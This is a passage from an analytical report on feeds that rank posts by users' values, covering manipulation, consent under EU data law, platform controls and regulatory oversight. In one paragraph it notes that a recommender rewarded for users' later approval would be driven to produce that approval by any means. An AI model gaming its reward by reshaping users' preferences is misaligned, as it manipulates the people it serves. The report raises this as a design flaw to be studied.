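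Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Ashton and Franklin reject this requirement because people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) give guilt trips as an example in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They accept covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire.

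Guilt trips are strong evidence that manipulation can be open. The target often sees what is going on and resents it, so this is not persuasion. It is not coercion either, because coercion, on a definition that Carroll and colleagues themselves cite, leaves the target with only one acceptable option. If designers put a notice on Martin's feed saying that it may make him more concerned with status, the influence would be less covert, but the posts could still work by making him feel inferior.

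The last element is harm, which one definition describes as leaving a person worse off on balance than they would otherwise have been. Small losses add up, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* contrasts an evening's undone laundry with years lost to scrolling. For Martin, the comparison is between a higher income and lost friendships. The result depends on how much weight each deserves, and Martin's view of that has changed. Some influence that bypasses deliberation seems beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out.

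Knowing whether an influence was manipulative is therefore not enough to tell whether the resulting change is acceptable. A feed that nobody designed to exploit Martin could still leave him with priorities he regrets, and a manipulative campaign could get him to quit smoking.

### Adaptive preferences and later endorsement

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to the options available. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that people's stated preferences cannot be taken at face value, because unequal power shapes what they want from work and whether they stand up for themselves. The "convenient" preferences in the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues were adaptive too.

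Adapting is often sensible. A runner with a damaged knee who learns to love swimming has not been deceived. Martin's case is suspicious because he could still have the life he used to value, and the feed merely stopped showing it to him.

Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of users like Martin a more varied feed for several months, then comparing the two halves with the PVQ. If the concern with status fades in the half with the varied feed, it probably depended on a narrow supply of posts. If it persists, the result is less clear, because the users may endorse their new priorities, or they may have taken jobs and made friends that keep those priorities in place.

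Another test is whether people approve of a change once it has happened. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand what they want, such as how much time to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them again afterwards. Later approval is weak evidence by itself. Martin already approves, and a system rewarded for such approval would have an incentive to produce it by any means, which is the flaw in the final-reward objective.

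Requiring approval both before and after a change would protect Martin, who did not want to become devoted to status. It would also rule out some changes that most people consider good. A man who despises foreigners may not want to become tolerant, but may be grateful years later that he did. Anyone who would allow his change and forbid Martin's must judge that tolerance is better than status, and so choose which values the system should promote. Carroll and colleagues accept that asking users does not avoid such judgements. It may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences, and a platform has a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time on it.

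Later approval is better evidence that a change was acceptable if the person knows what caused the change. Suppose the platform showed Martin that posts about status had grown from 5% to 40% of his feed, along with the answers he gave about his priorities when he joined. He might be dismayed, or he might say that he has grown up and prefers his new life. The feed helped form the standards he would be using, so even informed approval would not be conclusive. But it would be much better evidence than his clicks, or than the satisfaction of someone who doesn't know that his feed changed him.

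## Consent to value profiling and to being influenced

Asking people for permission before a system changes them avoids some of the problems of asking for their approval afterwards. But a single "I agree" button can combine permission to collect data about someone, to infer their values from it, and to influence them. A woman might let a news app record which articles she opens, but dislike its estimating how religious she is and object strongly if it tries to make her more religious.

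### The conditions of valid consent

Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made through a statement or a clear action. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Orange Romania* (C-61/19) that people must be able to see easily what their consent will lead to, according to *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations.

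| Condition | Collecting data | Inferring values | Influencing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The platform can list what it records | It can name the values it estimates and the likely error | Nobody can predict the effect on one person |
| Specific | Each type of data can have its own choice | Each use can have its own choice, but new inferences are always possible | One general permission is vague, and a choice for every post is unworkable |
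| Freely given | Possible if the service works without the data | Possible if the service works without the profile | Difficult, because every feed has some influence |
| Revocable | The platform can stop and delete the data | It can delete the scores, though trained models may keep traces | The change may remain |

Inferences are harder to describe in advance than data collection, because the same clicks can later support conclusions that nobody foresaw when the user agreed. One person's consent also affects other people. If 10,000 users fill in a value questionnaire, the platform can train a model to predict their answers from their clicks, then use it to infer the values of users who declined to answer. Declining protects those users only if the platform also needs their permission to infer their values.

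### Why consent to influence is hardest

Informed consent to influence would require a forecast of how a user's values would change, and the field experiments on feeds do not provide one for anybody. A platform could honestly warn a user that its feed may change what she cares about, but it could not tell her in which direction or by how much.

Ashton and Franklin propose "preference-change consent", in which a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences would ask the user before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, but acknowledge that it does not describe the film's effect on a viewer. Choosing a film is also a single decision, whereas a feed may show hundreds of posts a day, each with a tiny effect, and few people would put up with a question before every post.

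Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender tell users which preferences it has inferred. If it infers that someone likes 1970s musicals, the user can confirm or reject this, and the system can treat a rejected inference as an anomaly. For values, this would catch some mistakes, such as a high security score that came from idle clicks on burglary stories, but not a change that the feed had already caused, because the user would sincerely confirm the new score. Renewing consent every year has the same weakness, since Martin would probably renew it gladly.

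Withdrawing consent stops future processing, and the GDPR often entitles the user to have the data deleted, but deletion does not restore the user's earlier priorities or undo the follows that a feed has prompted. Since no feed is neutral, a user who wants to avoid all influence would have to leave the platform.

People consent to other things with uncertain and permanent effects, such as surgery. But a surgeon can quote complication rates from earlier patients and must operate competently whatever the patient has signed. Platforms have no comparable figures for changes in users' values.

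### From a questionnaire to an advertisement

Suppose Nora, who lives in Spain, joins a social network that can rank her feed by her values. She answers a short questionnaire that scores her on Schwartz's four groups of values, and agrees that the platform may use her answers to order her feed. The platform then estimates her scores on all 19 individual values from her clicks. Because she often reads posts about Easter processions, it gives her a high score for tradition. It lets advertisers target people with high tradition scores, and Nora sees an advertisement for a religious private school.

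Her answers and the estimated scores are personal data under Article 4, because they relate to an identifiable person. An estimate can be personal data even if it is wrong. Estimating her values is also profiling, which Article 4 defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A platform will usually rely on consent, on a contract that requires the processing, or on a legitimate interest that the user's interests and rights do not override. Consent fits the questionnaire well because Nora knows what she is answering and why.

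The platform might also argue that it needs Nora's answers to provide the service she signed up for. The Court of Justice took a strict view of such arguments in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a 2023 ruling on how Meta combines data about its users. It held that personalised content did not appear necessary for a social network, because users could receive an equivalent service without it. But Nora asked specifically for a value-ranked feed, so a contract could plausibly cover the use of her answers.

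Nora's agreement does not cover the estimates from clicks, which come from different data and are much more detailed. The platform could ask her again or claim a legitimate interest in improving the feed. If it does the latter, she can object under Article 21, and the platform must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. But she can only object if she knows about the profiling.

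Advertising is a separate purpose and needs its own legal basis. In the same ruling, the Court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and that Meta's interest in doing so did not override the users' interests. Article 21 also gives Nora an unconditional right to stop profiling for direct marketing.

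Article 22 probably helps Nora less. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that targeted advertising usually has no such effects but sometimes can, for instance when a company repeatedly shows advertisements for expensive loans to people in financial trouble. The rule fits a feed poorly because each decision to show Nora a post is trivial, even if a thousand such decisions could change her priorities.

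### When a value score is sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special-category data, which includes data revealing political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. A contract or a legitimate interest is not enough to let a company process such data. An exception must also apply, and for a commercial feed the obvious one is explicit consent.

The Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which the authorities published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. Readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name, so the Court treated the publication as processing of special-category data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. In C-252/21, it held that data about visits to certain websites or apps can also be special-category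 data if they reveal, for example, a user's political opinions. It makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain sensitive information.

Neither case was about values. The GDPR does not define "philosophical beliefs", and the Court has not settled whether a Schwartz profile reveals them, so the argument that follows is not established law.

Most value scores probably do not reveal such beliefs. Schwartz's values are goals that nearly everyone shares to some degree, and a high score for stimulation reveals little about someone's view of the world. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, held in *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982) that convictions must reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance" to be protected. Ranking pleasure above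 achievement hardly meets that standard. If every hint about a person's values counted as sensitive, almost all browsing data would too.

Other scores come closer to revealing beliefs. For example, one tradition item in the 57-item PVQ is about following the customs of one's family or religion. Values also predict political attitudes to some extent. Such predictions are often wrong, but the law may not require certainty. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court of Justice held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies reveals health data about the customer, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else.

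The argument for treating a profile as sensitive is therefore strongest when a company uses it to pick out people by their religious, moral or political outlook, and weakest for a single score such as stimulation. Nora's tradition score is an example of the stronger case, because it comes from her interest in a religious event and a religious school uses it to find customers. This distinction may matter little in practice, because the court in C-252/21 also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set. A platform that stores all 19 scores in one profile would be prudent to ask for explicit consent.

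Article 26 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, even with the user's explicit consent. If Nora's tradition score falls into that category, the platform may not use it to target her with the school's advertisements. The ban covers only advertisements, so with her explicit consent the platform could still use the score to move an unpaid post by the school to the top of her feed, where it might influence her just as much.

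### Paying to refuse

Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without being penalised. In C-252/21, the Court said that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In November 2023, Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to either accept personalised advertising or pay monthly for a service without advertisements.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, responded in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms will in most cases be unable to obtain valid consent if they offer only these two options. It said they should consider adding another free option, such as one with advertisements that use little or no personal data. The Board did not forbid fees, but said they must not be so high that users have no real choice.

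The European Commission reached a similar conclusion under another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to obtain consent before combining personal data between services, and to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million because neither of its two options was such an alternative, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025).

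In November 2024, Meta added a free option with less personalised advertisements. Users found it only after choosing between paying and seeing advertisements, and a screen before it told them they were "all set". In June 2025 the European Commission warned of possible daily fines because Meta planned only limited changes, RTÉ reported. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) then announced that Meta would present new options in January 2026.

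BEUC considers these options an improvement but still unlawful. Meta removed the "all set" screen, but users still see the less personalised option only after they have declined to pay. People who choose it may have their browsing interrupted by ad breaks, which BEUC says missing data cannot explain. The fully personalised option is also probably already selected for users who had it before. BEUC is a campaigning organisation, and it infers how users behave from the design of the screens without measuring their choices. Its point about the breaks is still persuasive, because an alternative with extra interruptions is hard to call equivalent.

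Nobody outside Meta and the Commission knows how many people choose the less personalised option. Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising revenue in Europe rose 18% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% in the United States and Canada. Meta's finance chief had said in July that the new option was affecting European results. This suggests a fair number of people use it, but growth rates also depend on exchange rates and the local economy.

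As of December 2026, the latest reports indicate that the case is still open. Meta appealed against the fine in July 2025, according to Infobae, and described the dispute as unresolved in a July 2026 filing. The Commission had said it would assess the take-up of the new option but had published no figures by late October. A June 2026 court ruling in Meta's favour, covered in Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026), concerned Facebook Marketplace's status under the DMA, not the consent case.

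Even a full victory for the Commission would not resolve Nora's situation, because the dispute is about data for advertising. If a user chooses less personalised advertisements, the platform may still order her feed by her estimated values.

### How people respond to consent prompts

Several experiments have measured what people do when a website asks for permission. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. More visitors accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The team estimated that fewer than 0.1% would allow third-party cookies if the notice asked about each purpose with nothing selected in advance.

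*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum legal requirements tested. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the results fit those from the German website.

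People also rarely read what they accept. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 American students to join an invented social network. Almost three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service included a clause requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and 98% of participants missed both.

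Users may be sensible to ignore these texts, since reading every policy would take far too long and most never cause trouble. But a click on "accept" then shows mainly that the user wanted to get to the website. If moving a button changes the answer of one person in five, a high consent rate is poor evidence that people agree.

These studies tested consent to cookies and general terms. Consent to value profiling might work better when people answer dozens of questions about their priorities, because they are already thinking about those priorities and the platform could explain then how it will use the answers. People have no such moment of reflection when software estimates their values from clicks.

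### The Digital Omnibus

Consent may soon matter less in EU law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI part became law in 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still being negotiated. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

The most important change for value profiling is the Council's plan to clarify when companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI systems. In The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb says that the new Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in such uses. Its founder, Max Schrems, argues that personalised advertising could then become lawful without consent if a company uses AI for it. This is an opponent's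 reading, and EU courts might interpret the article more narrowly. If he is right, the effect on feeds would be very large, because modern recommenders are AI systems. Nora would then have to object to the profiling instead of being asked first.

The Council would also allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems. It added safeguards to this exception, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Whether a value profile counts as special-category data might then matter less for a platform's models, but the society does not list the DSA, which contains the advertising ban, among the laws the package would change.

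Accounts differ on whether the Council would narrow the definition of personal data. noyb says user IDs and tracking IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The Council says it keeps the definition and only adds a provision on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, helps to explain the disagreement by describing how the same data could be personal for a company that can identify the individual but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. Nora's profile would therefore still be personal data for her social network, which knows her account, but perhaps not for a research firm that receives only coded scores.

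The Council also removed the Commission's proposal to let people set their cookie preferences once, in their browser, which would have spared them many of the prompts they now click away. It wants to let companies refuse more requests from people who ask to see their data. Nora might need to make such a request to find out her tradition score. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how Uber drivers used these requests to find out how software made decisions about them, and reports a trade union study which concludes that the Commission's proposals would make this harder.

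None of these changes applied as of December 2026. Members of the European Parliament had proposed more than a thousand amendments on the GDPR and cookie rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November, notes that negotiations can begin only once the Parliament adopts its position.

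### Duties that do not depend on consent

Another way to rely less on consent is to give companies duties that apply whatever the user has agreed to. EU law already contains some, such as the DSA's ban on sensitive profiling for advertising and the GDPR principle of data minimisation, which allows companies to use only the data they need. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Court of Justice held that this principle bars a platform from basing advertising on all the personal data it has gathered, without limits on time or type of data.

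Data minimisation favours the questionnaire over estimates from clicks. The European Data Protection Board, quoted by BEUC, says that extensive tracking is harder to reconcile with this principle than advertising for which users "actively and consciously determine their own preferences". The same reasoning could apply to feeds. If Nora's answers are enough to rank the posts in her feed, the platform has a weaker case for also analysing everything she clicks on.

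The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a broader duty for companies that hold a great deal of personal data. As "information fiduciaries", they would be barred from using what they know about people against them, as doctors and lawyers are. This duty would suit influence well because nobody would have to predict a feed's effects in advance. If a company saw its users becoming preoccupied with status and knew they had not wanted this, it would have to respond.

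Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that a company can be loyal to its users while it earns money by holding their attention for advertisers. This is a serious objection to a general duty of loyalty, because courts would have to decide case by case what loyalty requires of a business whose income depends on holding users' attention. Precise duties are easier to enforce. For example, a law could forbid platforms to use value questionnaires for advertising, or require them to delete estimated scores after a few months.

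Duties also raise the problem of who decides what is good for users. A rule requiring feeds to make people more tolerant would impose a value on them, no matter how many people share it. Rules about methods and data avoid much of this difficulty. A regulator can forbid a platform to target people's insecurities, for example, without deciding how much anyone should care about status. Nora could still choose a feed that promotes tradition and withdraw her answers later, but her consent would not allow the platform to sell access to her profile or exploit what it reveals.

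## Who sets the values: user controls, communities and platform defaults

Someone has to choose how much weight a value-ranked feed gives each value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a platform, a community or an individual user could apply their method. Outside software is a fourth possibility, since the Alexandria extension by Kolluri and colleagues re-ranks X feeds without X's involvement.

| Who sets the weights | What they can change | Whom this serves | How it can fail |
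|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Every stage of the feed, for everyone | The company, and users where their interests coincide | Revenue overrides the stated values, or the owner promotes its own |
| User | Whatever settings the platform offers | The user | Few people find the settings, or the platform gives them little influence |
| Community | The feed of its members or subscribers | The majority, or whoever runs the feed | It overrules members who disagree |
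| Outside software | The order of posts the platform supplies, and sometimes the selection | The user, and the software's maker | The platform blocks it, or its maker has other interests |

Only the platform can apply value weights to the whole network when it gathers candidate posts. It also decides which changes to launch, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that engagement often dominates this decision. A single setting for everyone suits some people badly. For example, platforms typically move misinformation down the feed. Some users would rather not see it at all, while others want to know which false stories their relatives are reading so they can discuss those stories with them.

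Communities have more power on decentralised networks. On Mastodon, users join servers that each have their own moderation policy, and a server could in principle rank posts for its members. Bluesky lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help people create their own. A feed for birdwatchers could promote posts that express concern for nature and demote those that express dominance. Subscribers who dislike the result can switch feeds without leaving the network.

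A community that wants to decide together which values its feed promotes needs a rule for combining its members' preferences. Suppose five members want to weight tradition at −1, −1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is −0.1, so the feed would slightly demote tradition even though three of the five want to promote it. The median is 0.4, so the feed would promote tradition no matter how strongly the other two object.

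### Controls on the large platforms

Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists the settings on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. These vary by region and device, and include a chronological feed, a setting for political recommendations, a list of words to hide and a way to pause suggested posts for 30 days. In 2025 and 2026, several companies added controls that let users say more directly what they want to see.

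Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) and its later updates, the feature started in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos. Since June 2026 it has covered the main feed, Reels and the Explore page worldwide, in English.

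Threads users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the feature in February 2026 for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The request changes the user's feed for three days, and other people can repost it to change their own feeds in the same way. Because the post is public, other people can see when someone asks for more about a religion or less about dieting.

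YouTube's "Your custom feed" lets users create a separate feed by writing a prompt. heise online's *YouTube* reports that the feature began as a small test in November 2025 and needs an active viewing history. By May 2026 it was available in English to signed-in viewers in the United States, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *"Your Custom Feed" feature on YouTube*. The prompt eventually expires, but YouTube says that videos watched in this feed may influence the standard one, so a passing request could affect recommendations after the user has forgotten it.

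TikTok has sliders for more than ten categories, such as dance and sports, and added one for AI-generated content in November 2025 (eWeek, *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos*, 2025). Users can reduce AI-generated content but cannot remove it completely (TechRepublic, *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed*, 2025).

These controls mostly deal with topics. Meta's examples for Threads are podcasts, a basketball game and a television show. A user who wants fewer posts that celebrate dominance can ask for less sport, but such posts may also be about politics or business. Users could name a value in a written request instead, though it is unknown how well these systems would follow it.

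### Whether the buttons work

The evidence on older controls is mixed. In 2022 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, a study of YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers shared about 568 million video recommendations, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022), and a machine learning model judged how similar the videos were. Engadget reported that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

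A year later, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found that the "not interested" button removed 88% of unwanted recommendations on average. They used automated accounts that first watched videos on a topic and then repeatedly rejected that topic on the homepage. Real people press the button occasionally and keep watching videos that may resemble the ones they rejected. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, although YouTube may also have changed its system, and the studies measured unwanted videos differently.

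In the most detailed recent test, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained automated TikTok accounts to receive many cooking videos. They then copied the accounts' viewing histories to new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. Over each account's next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "not interested". The last group had to reject only about ten videos each to bring the share down to roughly that of a new account without a copied history.

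The team then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then began to watch it again, while others continued to reject it. Compared with the second group, the topic came back for the first group in 11 of 15 tests where the accounts had rejected it by skipping the videos, and in 5 of 15 where they had used the button.

This is reasonable if the user has changed their mind about cooking. Someone trying to stay away from betting may want the button to outweigh a relapse, because it reflects the preferences they want to have. The accounts in these tests went back to watching every video on the topic, so the results do not show whether a single lapse would have the same effect. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that a statistically clear reduction may still disappoint real users, who are less persistent than software.

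Such findings also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes. Watching a video now had the strongest effect on later recommendations, and the system may have ignored explicit actions by some of the automated accounts.

### Why defaults matter more

A control that works has no effect on people who don't know about it. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% did not know about the "not interested" button. Of those who did, 83% had used it, or about 46% of the whole sample. That is a lot of people, but pressing a button takes much less thought than setting value weights. On TikTok, the same button is in the "share" menu or appears after a long press on the video.

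Even people who find a control may struggle to use it. In the slider experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, some participants with all 19 sliders said there were too many options, while some who were limited to a few found it hard to choose which values to change.

Suppose 5% of a platform's users turn up a setting for tolerance, and the share of posts expressing tolerance in their feeds rises from 10% to 20%. The average share across all users then rises by half a percentage point. If the company instead raises the share from 10% to 11% for the 95% who never touch the settings, the average rises by almost a full point, because the smaller change reaches far more people.

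The default also determines what people see before they form an opinion about the settings. Most participants in the experiment on X's algorithm had been using the engagement feed, although X also offered a chronological one. Some surely preferred the engagement feed, but others may never have considered the alternative. Laws that require platforms to offer a second feed, as EU law does for the largest ones, therefore have a limited effect if the engagement feed stays the default.

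### Software that searches for the user

Outside software could spare users much of this work. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes a system in which a language model follows plain-language instructions and uses a platform's recommendations to build a different list. The system needs no cooperation from the platform and no access to other users' data.

Suppose someone opens the page of a recent action film and wants five films from before 1990 and five newer ones. The site suggests ten similar films, all recent. The language model picks the one most likely to lead to older films, opens its page in the background and adds the ten films suggested there to its pool. It can do this eight times, collecting up to 90 films, and then chooses ten to show. A program that only re-orders the original suggestions could not find the older films.

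Sato tested the method on existing data about films, music and household goods, using a simple recommender in place of the platform's. Each test used 100 people's records. The method produced an even split between old and new films in 68% of cases, whereas the original recommender never did. For cheap and expensive products, the success rate rose from 16% to 64%. The average number of music genres in a list rose from 2.5 to 4.3.

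These results show that the software can follow simple instructions about the mix of items. The tests did not measure how well the new lists suited people's tastes, so it is unclear whether people would like them. Further searching barely improved results on the price test. Sato attributes this to the difficulty of guessing a price from a product's name. Values that are hard to recognise in a post, such as humility, would probably cause the same problem.

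Outside software also works only if the platform tolerates it. Loading eight extra pages per visit takes time and burdens the site. Sato suggests storing recommendations from the user's normal browsing instead, but a company that earns money from its own ranking could still try to block the software. The user must also trust whoever makes the software. If a shopping agent's maker earned commission on sales, it would also have a conflict of interest.

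### Should users be able to mute a value?

The main argument for user control is that it respects people's autonomy. People differ in what they need from a feed, and many already try to steer theirs indirectly, for instance by liking posts they don't care about so that other posts appear less often.

The main worry is that people will use this control to shut out values they oppose. A user who gives tolerance a weight of −1 and leaves everything else at 0 will see posts about tolerance last, if at all. They may forget why people hold that value, or come to believe that few do.

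How much harm muting does probably depends on what people mute. In the experiment on divisive posts, people who saw fewer of them felt slightly warmer towards the other party, so muting hostility could make users more open to opponents. In the Facebook experiment, reducing posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation, which suggests that one-sided feeds may do less damage over a few months than critics fear. But participants couldn't mute values in either experiment, and neither lasted for years.

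Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two remedies, one of which is to limit how far a user can shift a value. For example, if at least 4% of posts express tradition in nine out of ten feeds, the platform could make 4% the minimum. Someone who mutes tradition would then still see about four such posts in every hundred.

A minimum based on a value's usual level protects that value from one user's settings but not from a general loss of interest. If most people turned tradition down, its usual level would fall and the minimum would fall too. The minimum also carries over the effects of the old ranking. If an engagement feed had shown very little content expressing concern for nature, a minimum based on that feed would protect very little of it.

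The other remedy is "bridging", or promoting posts that people on different sides appreciate. Suppose 80% of one group and 10% of another approve of post A, while 45% and 40% approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, A has the higher average approval, 45% to 42.5%. A simple bridging rule could instead rank each post by its lower figure, which puts B (40%) ahead of A (10%). For a user who has muted tradition, such a rule might choose a post about a grandmother's holiday recipes over one condemning modern families.

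Critics can object that both remedies impose someone's values. The limit assumes that everyone should encounter every value, even someone who has muted dominance after years of bullying. Bridging favours agreement, so an accurate complaint by a minority may rank low because the majority dislikes it. Someone also has to choose which groups to bridge, and a rule designed around political parties may not bridge a religious or ethnic divide.

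These objections are sound, but no feed is neutral. A reasonable compromise would be to make bridging the default and let users turn it off. Most people would probably keep it, and those with good reason to avoid certain posts could still avoid them. The compromise would do little about users determined to hear only their own side, since they would be the most likely to turn it off.

### When an owner or government sets the weights

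Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a central platform or a government could use their approach to impose values on people. A government could promote conformity and demote independent thought without deleting any posts, so writers would have nothing specific to complain about.

Sliders would not prevent this if the platform secretly added its own weights to the user's. Suppose a user sets dominance to −0.2 and the platform adds 0.5. The true weight is then 0.3, so the feed promotes posts expressing dominance when the user wanted them demoted. Moving the slider further down would still reduce such posts, so the control would appear to work.

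An owner could also change what the labels mean without changing the weights. If the owner instructed the language model to treat any criticism of officials as a threat to the stability of society, users who asked for more posts about security would see less criticism, without knowing that the weight they had freely chosen applied to it.

The experiment on X's algorithm suggests that a modest change in a feed can shift political opinions. Users would probably not notice a small hidden weight, since most participants in the experiment on divisive posts noticed no change when a browser extension re-ranked their feeds. Finding such a weight would require comparing many users' feeds with the posts the platform could have shown them.

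## Disclosure, audits and legal limits on personalisation

Someone who compares feeds from outside can at best infer that a platform has added a hidden weight, but a regulator with legal powers could demand to see it. To oversee a feed that ranks by values, the regulator would need the ranking objective (whatever the system maximises, such as predicted replies or a match with the user's values), the value weights, the labels and the instructions that produced them, and the profile the platform has inferred for each user.

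All of this describes the system but not its influence. An overseer therefore also needs measurements of how people who used the feed came to differ from similar people who did not.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers part of this list. Some of its duties apply to all online platforms except small ones. The strictest apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission supervises these services. Chatbots are harder to classify. They usually don't publish their users' posts, as online platforms do, but one that searches the web may count as a search engine.

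| What an overseer needs | Closest duty in the DSA | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking objective | Describe the main ranking parameters (Article 27) | Exact numbers |
| Value labels and weights | Explain the algorithm to regulators on request (Article 40) | Any standard for how accurate the labels must be |
| Inferred profile | Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | A view of the profile, which users must request under the GDPR |
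| Measured effects | Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Any mention of changes in users' values |

### Explaining the formula and offering a choice

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A platform could probably comply by saying that replies count for more than likes, without revealing whether one reply is worth two likes or 54.

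A platform that ranked by values would have to disclose this if values were among its main criteria, but it could keep its instructions to the labelling model private. Its owner could therefore rewrite those instructions to change what the labels mean without changing the published description.

Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Platforms commonly offer a chronological feed, but the article does not require one. If a platform scored every post for tolerance and showed all users the same posts in the same order, it would probably not be profiling them, because it would be evaluating posts rather than users. The platform could then offer this as its Article 38 feed, and users who refuse profiling would get a feed ordered by the values the designers chose.

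Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It clearly applies to misleading buttons and menus, but whether it applies to the order of posts is less certain. The article excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers.

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission recommends that feeds for minors rely more on what children explicitly ask to see than on their behaviour. That would favour asking minors about their values, with sliders or a questionnaire, over estimating those values from clicks, though the guidelines do not deal with value profiles.

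### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A right to choose a feed without profiling is of little use if the app keeps switching back to the profiled one. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this in September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling, but switched users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section.

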